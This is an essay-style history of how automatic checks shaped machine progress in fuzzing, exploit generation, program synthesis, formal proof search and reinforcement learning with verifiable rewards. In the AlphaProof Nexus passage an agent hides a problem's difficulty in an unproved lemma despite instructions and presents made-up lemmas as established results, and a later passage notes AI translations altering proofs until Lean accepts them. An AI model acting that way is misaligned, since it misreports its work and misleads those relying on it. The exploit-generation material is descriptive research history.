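Michal Zalewski's fuzzer american fuzzy lop (AFL), released in 2013, gets more out of the failures by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, describes a loop that, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

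1. Take a file from a queue, which starts with a few examples supplied by the user.
2. Trim the file as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
3. Mutate the file many times and run the program on each new version.
4. If a version makes the program move between two parts of its code in a way that no earlier input did, add that version to the queue.
5. Go on to the next file in the queue.

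AFL saves any input that causes a crash.

If the program compares the four-byte code one byte at a time, an input with the right first byte gets slightly further than the others, and AFL keeps it. Each byte then takes about 256 tries, so the whole code takes about 1,000 instead of 4.3 billion. If the program compares all four bytes at once, AFL can't detect partial progress, and the search still takes about 4.3 billion tries unless the user gives AFL a dictionary of likely codes.

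The fuzzer still relies on a crash to tell it that an input has found a bug, because an input can reach new code without triggering one. Coverage (the record of which code has run) provides something like the graded score in Wei's list of conditions, because it lets the fuzzer rank the inputs that don't cause a crash.

AFL still generated inputs crudely. Its technical notes describe it as a collection of hacks whose only principles are speed, reliability and ease of use. More sophisticated methods analysed the program to work out which inputs would reach a given point. These looked very promising in experiments, but Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, found them too slow and unreliable to replace simple mutation. According to *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022), researchers in industry and universities had spent the previous five years mainly improving AFL.

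### Improving the check

A program that reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved often keeps running, so crashes are an unreliable sign of this important kind of bug. Heartbleed, a flaw of this kind that exposed secrets on web servers, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, according to the US Defense Department's research agency (DARPA, 2016). A fuzzer could trigger such an error without detecting it, in which case the oracle rejected a successful attempt.

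AddressSanitizer, which Google released in 2011, turns these silent errors into crashes, which any fuzzer can detect. It surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and keeps a compact map of the bytes the program may use. Code added to the program checks this map at every read or write and stops the program if the access is illegal. The tool also delays the reuse of freed memory to catch programs that still try to access it.

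Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues report in *AddressSanitizer* that the tool detected over 300 previously unknown bugs in ten months of testing on Chromium, the open-source browser, and that 210 of them involved memory the program had already freed. The bugs came mainly from fuzzing and from Chromium's existing unit tests. Those from the unit tests are better evidence of what the tool added, because developers had already been running the same tests without it.

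The check also had to be fast. AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73% on average, while two established tools, which detected a somewhat different set of errors, slowed them 10-fold and 20-fold. With a 73% slowdown, a computer can test 58% as many inputs per hour. If the tool detects nearly every memory error, it finds more bugs than checking only for crashes when fewer than 58% of those errors cause a crash. For a tool that slows programs 20-fold, fewer than 5% must cause a crash. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation now gives a typical slowdown of twofold.

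Serebryany and colleagues state that the tool has no false positives, so false accepts are close to zero. It misses some errors, such as when a program accesses memory so far past the end of one block that it lands in another block it is allowed to use.

### A trillion attempts for each bug

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software with the help of sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer. By May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. In August 2023, the totals were 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs, according to figures preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

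When generating inputs takes little compute, fuzzing can find many bugs even if very few inputs reveal one. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. If it had run at that rate for the whole period, it would have tried about 1.5 trillion inputs for each bug.

Of those first bugs, 264 were potential security vulnerabilities. The rest were still worth fixing, but checking for a crash can only establish that a program has a bug, not that an attacker could use it.

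### From crashes to exploits

*Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how many crash-causing bugs were exploitable. The researchers ran a simple fuzzer on 1,168 programs from the Debian version of Linux. In about 13 minutes it produced 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs. They analyzed the bugs manually and found that only five would let an attacker take control of the program. A check that treated every crash as proof of such a flaw would have wrongly accepted the other 47.

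A working exploit is a much stricter check, and the team's system, Mayhem, could sometimes produce one without human help. Mayhem treated a program's input as a set of unknowns and worked out what conditions they had to meet for the program to follow a particular path. It then added a logical condition defining a successful attack, and a solver searched for an input that met all the conditions. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five bugs, taking between half a second and 28 seconds for each. It failed on the fifth because a single unnecessary condition made the problem too hard for the solver.

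In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues generated exploits for five Microsoft programs (*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*), but they started from the official patches, which indicate where each flaw lies. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (*AEG*, 2011) built the first system that both found bugs and produced exploits for them. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown flaws.

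The method was cheap where it worked. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that Mayhem, when run on 37,391 Debian programs, found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that could open a command shell. He puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. For comparison, he cites a hacker known as Loki, who won $145,000 at a 2016 contest for exploiting three major web browsers, or about $48,000 each.

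However, the two prices are for different goods. *Automatic Exploit Generation* reported that, as of February 2013, such tools could typically handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not large programs such as Internet Explorer. Every branch in a program can double the number of paths to examine, so 30 branches can produce a billion paths. Heelan's *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* gives a similar account of his own 2009 system, which worked in some settings with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices. Scaling it to something like a web browser remained an open problem. In both cases, the researchers could define and check success precisely, but they still could not find an input that succeeded against the software attackers most wanted to break.

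### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA held a hacking tournament in Las Vegas for computer systems that operated without human help. Over 100 teams had registered, and seven systems reached the final. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive, the final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. The systems received unfamiliar programs, each with at least one deliberately planted flaw, and had to attack their opponents' copies and repair their own.

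Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how the organisers scored the contest. There were far too many submissions for people to judge, so every measurement had to be automatic. For each program in each round, a machine's score was the product of three numbers:

- Availability, from 0 to 1, which fell if the machine's version of the program failed functional tests or used too much time or memory.
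- Security, which was 2 if no opponent broke into that version during the round and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation, which was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents that the machine successfully attacked.

The organisers worked hard to make these checks reliable. Each program's author had to supply a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, along with the logic to judge the replies. A machine could prove an attack either by crashing the target with pre-agreed values in two of the processor's registers, or by returning four bytes of secret data that changed whenever the target restarted. Neither was likely to happen by chance, though one team submitted random guesses at the secret and guessed right once.

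The organisers had no comparable check for security. They could only observe whether anybody broke in, so the scoring reflected Christiano's asymmetry between attack and defence.

Mayhem, entered by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Communications of the ACM gives the top three scores as 270,042 for Mayhem, 262,036 for Xandra and 254,452 for Mechanical Phish, with less than 11% between first and last place. These narrow margins are weak evidence of differences in hacking skill, because a machine that did nothing scored 2 out of a possible 4 on any program that nobody successfully attacked, while a machine that replaced a program scored zero on it for a full round. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) notes that Mayhem won even though delays in receiving data left it doing nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds.

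Together, the machines proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable in the time available, even though they had fast, accurate checks and could retry freely. This is a better measure of their ability. All 82 programs contained planted flaws and were much smaller than most real network software.

The contest also led to some reward hacking by the people who built the machines. The organisers wanted repairs aimed at specific flaws, so they penalised the extra memory and computing time that general-purpose protections need. They had padded each program with unnecessary data and computation so that these penalties wouldn't be too harsh on such small programs. Teams discovered the padding, removed it and used the freed memory and computing time for general-purpose protections. One team's attacks went into an endless loop after scoring, which tied up the opponent's computer and could slow its other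 programs.

Mayhem then entered the human tournament at DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the challenge. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, predicted that any result other than last place would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, according to the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). The next team had 73,368, and the winners, PPP from Carnegie Mellon, had 113,555. Brumley said Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. This was a respectable result against some of the best hackers in the world, although the organisers had redesigned that year's game around the machine tournament's challenge format.

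Brumley also advised PPP, so he could compare its members with Mayhem directly. They once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track more conditions than a person could hold in mind. The human players were better at deciding which parts of a program deserved attention and at inventing new kinds of attack. Mayhem also needed more than one method. Fuzzing found 67% of its bugs in the contest, but often only after slower logical analysis had reached a promising part of the code and passed it to the fuzzer.

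### What stayed out of reach

Some flaws never cause a crash. If an online shop shows one customer another customer's invoices, the program is running normally, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. Detecting the mistake requires a rule about who may see which invoice, which the shop has to supply.

Fuzzers also find these bugs when a developer can write such a rule down. Zalewski suggests making a program crash deliberately when, for example, it compresses a file and cannot recover the original, or when two libraries give different answers to the same calculation. Adding a check like this usually takes very little work, and he reports that it has exposed quite a few interesting bugs. The proposer does not change when the check is added, so in these cases the bugs had stayed hidden because there was no oracle.

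The crash check would catch other flaws if the fuzzer could propose inputs that reach them. Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, and a random change to the file almost always makes the checksum wrong. The program then rejects the input before running the code that contains the bug. Zalewski suggests that the developer switch off the checksum test while fuzzing. Code that runs only after a login and several messages in the right order is also hard to reach, and AFL had no direct support for network services. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes the same obstacle for its own tools.

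Fuzzing a software library also requires somebody to write a small program, known as a harness or fuzz target, that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library. Code without a harness goes untested however much computing power is available. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google had used a fuzz target written by a language model to find a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google said that the existing fuzz targets, all written by people, could not have discovered it. By then, AI-written targets had extended fuzzing to over 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits them with finding new vulnerabilities in critical software.

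Running every line of code can still miss bugs, because a line may fail only when the program is in a particular state. Google gave this as one reason such bugs can survive for so long.

This history supports the claim that easy automatic checks shape what machines learn to do first, but it is little help in predicting when they will learn it. Within the same programs, machines found tens of thousands of memory errors and crashes, while people still had to look for most mistakes in logic. Machines mostly found the kinds of bugs that the automatic checks could detect, and this range changed when developers improved the checks. Yet crashes were already easy to detect in 1990, and in 2016 the best automatic system still finished behind every human team. A forecast of expert-level machine hacking based only on the quality of the check would have been wrong for at least 26 years. For most of that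 time, the field lacked a system that could read a program, judge where it was likely to be weak and set up the test itself.

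## History: program synthesis and proof search

Program synthesis means having a computer write a program from a description of what the program should do. This description, called a specification, serves as the oracle, and the synthesizer searches for a program that meets it. A specification can cover logic as well as crashes, so synthesis had a richer check than fuzzing. But for decades, synthesis researchers had the same difficulty generating good candidates, as did researchers who used computers to search for mathematical proofs.

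### Learning from failing inputs

Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced the field's best-known method in 2006. As *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes it, the programmer supplied a "sketch" (a program with parts missing) and a correct reference program. The synthesizer had to complete the sketch so that the two programs always behaved the same way.

The method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) sets out the loop:

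1. The synthesizer proposes a program that works on all the inputs collected so far.
2. A checker looks for any input on which the program breaks the specification.
3. If no such input exists, the program is correct and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the synthesizer adds the failing input to its collection and goes back to step 1.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y, in a language with only 11 programs. Three of them return x, y or x + y. The other eight test either x < y or y < x, then return x or y for each outcome.

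| Round | Proposed program | Failing input | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 (returns 0 instead of 1) | 6 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 (returns 0 instead of 1) | 3 |
| 3 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 (returns 2 instead of 1) | 2 |
| 4 | if x < y then y, else x | none | 2 |

The two remaining programs are both correct, since they differ only in which way round the comparison is written. The synthesizer eliminated nine wrong programs by trying only three of them. A password check, which returns only yes or no, would have eliminated one program per attempt.

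The checker in step 2 is usually a solver, a tool that can prove that no input makes the candidate program fail. A candidate that passes therefore meets the specification on every input, which a test suite cannot guarantee.

Each round excludes at least one candidate, so the loop must end if the number of candidates is finite (*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, 2016). With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever (*Are There Good Mistakes?*, 2014). Even a finite search can be too large to complete. If each step of a program offers ten choices, there are 100,000 programs of five steps and 10^20 programs of 20 steps. Good counterexamples remove many candidates at once, but the synthesizer still has to find a candidate that fits all the counterexamples so far.

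### FlashFill and the limits of small languages

The method's first big commercial success was FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research described in 2011 and which became part of Excel 2013. FlashFill searches for short text-editing programs in a very small language. If a user has a column of full names and types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", it looks for a program that turns the full name into the abbreviated one, then runs that program on the other rows.

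FlashFill avoids trying every program by working backwards from the output. Each part of "A. Lovelace" must either come from the input or be fixed text. "Lovelace" is the last word of the input and "A" is its first letter, while the full stop and the space could be fixed text. This kind of deduction depends on the language the programs are written in. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) likewise says that in two related systems, FlashMeta and PROSE, examples can constrain the search when the language and its operations suit the task.

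A single example is also a weak test of whether a program is correct. A program that always writes "A. " and then copies the last word would pass, but it would turn "Grace Hopper" into "A. Hopper". FlashFill scores the programs that fit for plausibility and picks the highest-scoring one. If the user corrects a wrong row, the correction becomes another example, so the user acts as the checker does in CEGIS.

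Both the search and the check were hard to extend to large programs. Loops, data structures and calls to other software multiply the candidates, and too many different programs can fit a few examples. A complete specification would remove that ambiguity, but writing one for a large program can take as much work as writing the program. Researchers still refine the older approach. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) describes a system that enumerates programs and turns each counterexample into a rule that excludes similar programs. Sometimes the system can neither refute a candidate nor prove it correct, and it leaves the user to prove the candidate by hand.

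### Language models as proposers

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in 2022, replaced enumeration with a language model trained on public code and then on problems from programming competitions. In these competitions, contestants read a description in English and write a program that has to pass hidden tests. For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs and ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which about 99% of the programs failed.

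That could still leave 10,000 programs, many of them wrong. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on more inputs, grouped those with the same outputs, and submitted at most ten, from different groups. In simulated entries to ten recent contests, it ranked on average in the top 54% of contestants, slightly below the middle.

DeepMind's system solved 21% of its validation problems with 1,000 sampled programs and 34% with a million, so the thousandfold increase added less than the first 1,000 programs had achieved. A synthesizer that enumerated programs in an ordinary programming language would have solved almost none of these problems in a million attempts. The improvement came from the system that proposed the programs, since the example tests were the same kind that human contestants had used for years.

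FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, added feedback between attempts. One of its problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points on a grid with no three in a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around the edges of the grid. The language model wrote a short function that gave each point a priority, rather than listing the points directly. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. The score was the size of the resulting set.

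FunSearch put high-scoring functions back into the prompt and asked the language model for better ones, generating roughly a million samples. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, when the largest previously known had 496. A computer can check almost instantly that no three of the points lie on a line, since any two points determine the third and 512 points form only 130,816 pairs.

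AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from single functions to whole programs and could use several scores at once. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, where the score is the size of the outer hexagon. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Google reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%.

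These systems support the claim directly, because the automatic score guided the search at every step. But the method was narrow, and all its successes were objects or procedures that a computer could score by running a program. A theorem about all numbers or all possible circuits has no such score, because no finite number of trials can confirm it.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof can supply the missing check. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a computer verifies every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces automated proof search back to the Logic Theory Machine of 1956. In 1965, John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference that can in principle find a proof of any valid statement in standard first-order logic. If the statement is not valid, the search may never stop. As with CEGIS,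 the guarantee of eventual success did little to make a huge search practical.

Lean is now the best-known proof checker. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Someone writing a Lean proof applies steps called tactics, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing part of a proof, so a finished proof cannot contain it.

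A finished Lean proof was easy to check but hard to produce. Terence Tao and other leading mathematicians needed teams of volunteers to put a single modern proof into Lean. Most research mathematics therefore had an automatic checker available, but using it took a great deal of preparation.

GPT-f, an early language model for proofs, suggested steps for the Metamath proof checker. Jiang and colleagues report that Metamath's main library accepted 23 of its proofs, which were shorter than the existing proofs of the same theorems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by reinforcement learning, with the Lean proof checker checking its proofs, and it also searched for proofs in Lean when attempting the Olympiad problems. Experts first translated the problems into Lean, and some took AlphaProof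 up to three days to solve. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

Other systems soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean agents that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard university competition, and a third that solved 11. A fourth system, Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

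### When the checker guided the search

By 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, and most of the best-known results came with Lean proofs. These results directly support the claim that AI agents master automatically checkable tasks first only if Lean helped to find the proofs. If a model worked out the argument in ordinary prose and Lean only confirmed it, the model succeeded without using the automatic checker.

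Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is the clearest case of a proof checker's feedback guiding the search. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, already written in Lean. A language model edited a partial proof, Lean tried to compile it, and the model used any error messages to make its next edit. The full system solved nine problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

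Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it cannot identify the more promising of two unfinished ones. The full system used a cheaper language model to rank unfinished proofs, which gave the search a graded score, much as coverage does in fuzzing. It could also call AlphaProof to fill gaps. A basic version without either feature, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edited proofs using only Lean's error messages, later solved all nine problems too, but it cost more on the harder ones. The comparison covered only problems the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

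In failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma (an intermediate result) that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other attempts, it relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as established results. A reader might miss either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean the word "sorry" marked the missing proof.

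*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls #728 the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. In January 2026, Aristotle used a prose response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a formal proof in Lean. People then had to turn the Lean proof into readable mathematics.

For problem 1051, the order was reversed. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case without guidance from Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a separate system that later translated the published proof into Lean, with Lean guiding the translation. Aristotle had earlier failed to translate it after tens of hours.

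Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also a translation, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024. This is strong evidence that AI can now do the preparation that once made formal checking of proofs laborious, but it is not evidence about whether it can find new ones.

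### When the checker came afterwards

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI promised more "as we obtain them" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so the model had produced many of its arguments before anyone had fully checked them in Lean. AlphaCode made a million attempts and filtered them, but Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

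Most of the model's 372 results were general proofs rather than answers that a computer could test directly. Only 78 were counterexamples, the kind of result that AlphaEvolve's method suits best. The model solved under 10% of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it.

The same pattern probably holds for VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger grids, both are sums of many products, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

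Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0 and all large n. This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial in n. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives OpenAI's exponent as 5/4. A search like FunSearch could not have established either result, because each rules out every small circuit, including those nobody has thought of.

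Both proofs passed Lean's check. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic's consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's account, as summarized in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and converted the proof into Lean. That order suggests that Claude used Lean to confirm a proof it had already found, although it may also have tested parts of the argument in Lean along the way. OpenAI's release shows only that a formal proof accompanied the paper. The previous month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a standard logic problem must be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that the Lean proof of that result gives a slightly weaker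 bound than the paper, which also suggests that Lean was used for confirmation.

Some results had no reported use of Lean. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna and two co-authors posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. They credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model, and Aaronson quotes them as saying they checked the work themselves.

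These cases count against the view that AI needs an oracle while it works. Oracles may still matter in training, since a model may have learned to write sound prose proofs by practising on problems with checkable answers. Training experiments are needed to show how far such practice carries over.

Confirmation is still valuable because it lets people rely on a result before experts have worked through it. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations until the Lean check was finished. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code, after they turned out to contain a sign error.

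### What a formal check can miss

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

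Some formal proofs have passed the checker without proving the intended theorem. AlphaProof Nexus proved versions of two Erdős problems that used the wrong meaning of "density". After people corrected the statements, it solved those too. Among 290 of OpenAI's October results that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

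Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. An AI that translates a flawed prose proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The result is still sufficient if the task is to prove the theorem and the Lean statement is right, but it is a false accept if the task is to check whether the prose proof is correct.

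The check is not always quick, either. Xena reports that an attempt to compile the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and that compilation succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How long the wait was

AlphaCode achieved middling contest results 16 years after Solar-Lezama's counterexample loop. In mathematics, AlphaProof earned a silver-medal score 11 years after the first version of Lean and 68 years after the Logic Theory Machine. So, as in fuzzing, one could not predict when competence would arrive from the existence of good checks.

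Experts who knew the checks well also misjudged how soon AI would find proofs. In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his papers and verifying the proof. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

The long-awaited progress came when language models began proposing the steps. They had learned from human code and mathematics which steps were worth trying, so they wasted far fewer attempts. More computing power and larger libraries of formal mathematics also helped, and we cannot cleanly separate the effects of these three changes from the history alone. But the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is good evidence that the proposer was important, since it combined a general-purpose model with a checker that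 had existed for over a decade.

Progress was fast once the proposer was good enough to succeed sometimes. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came only 28 months after AlphaProof's Olympiad result in July 2024. For forecasting, the first occasional successes on a checkable task are therefore a much better warning than the existence of a checker. They may still give little notice, and later successes may no longer depend on the checker that made the early ones possible.

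## Training experiments: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

To find out what practice against an oracle teaches a model, researchers can change the rewards and keep everything else the same.

RLVR grew out of game-playing programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and its only feedback was whether it had won, drawn or lost. The rules of a game settle the result, but most of what people ask language models to do has no comparable test. Developers therefore trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its scores as rewards. In 2024, the developers of the open model Tülu 3 replaced this second model with a checking program on tasks whose answers could be checked automatically. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, credits them with the name RLVR.

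### Learning from a group of answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made RLVR widely known. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a question and sample a group of answers.
2. Check each answer with a program, which gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
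4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If the group has eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A rule called clipping gives no credit for moving a token's probability further once it has passed set limits, and a small penalty limits how far the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

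If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. DeepSeek used groups of 16. When a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, only 28% of groups that size contain a correct answer.

The program checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a valid derivation. DeepSeek also gave a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the correct tags.

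### What the method achieved

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the program checked about 5.3 million answers. Paying experts $50 an answer to do the checking would have cost over $260 million.

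Software engineering improved much less. The tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little large-scale training on software engineering tasks, and the finished R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. This fits Wei's condition that checks should be fast, although the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

Developers have since begun to pay for slower checks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports a single training run that cost $2.6 million and used thousands of graphics processors. The model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose with the spending. Generating attempts took 43.8% of the money and updating the model took 43.5%. The remaining 12.7%, about $330,000, went on grading, because the developers used AI agents to distinguish between solutions that the pass/fail tests scored the same.

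### Does training add ability?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not, or it may now reliably find solutions that the base model found only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts (pass@1 is ordinary accuracy). If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model even when k is large, because many attempts let the base model find even the solutions it rarely produces.

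Models trained with RLVR often lose their lead over their base models when both get more attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, they found a valid derivation for 24.

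Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 10% of attempts and a hard one on 1%. Its average accuracy is 5.5%, but in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one. If training raises the success rate to 60% on the easy problem and lowers it to zero on the hard one, average accuracy rises to 30%, but the model can no longer solve the hard problem in any number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found this pattern across benchmarks, where more questions lost all their verified solutions than gained a first one.

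*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that RLVR unavoidably makes a model worse at some problems, assuming that the model has a fixed set of strategies and that each strategy is the only way to solve some problems. The strategies' probabilities add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the model gets worse at the problems that only those others can solve. But the theorem cannot be used to tell whether RLVR adds ability, because it assumes that training only changes how often the model uses each strategy and never creates a new one.

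Others reply that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) argued that trained models would pull ahead of their base models with more training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence for and against this. When researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But they also tested 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training, and its base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports a trained model that stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for up to 128 attempts per problem, while Yue and colleagues found the opposite using models from the same project.

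*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why new ability could be hard to see. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the model will almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can hardly raise pass@256 and narrows the range of answers the model gives. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Despite this fall, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer in the group, by making the wrong answers less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

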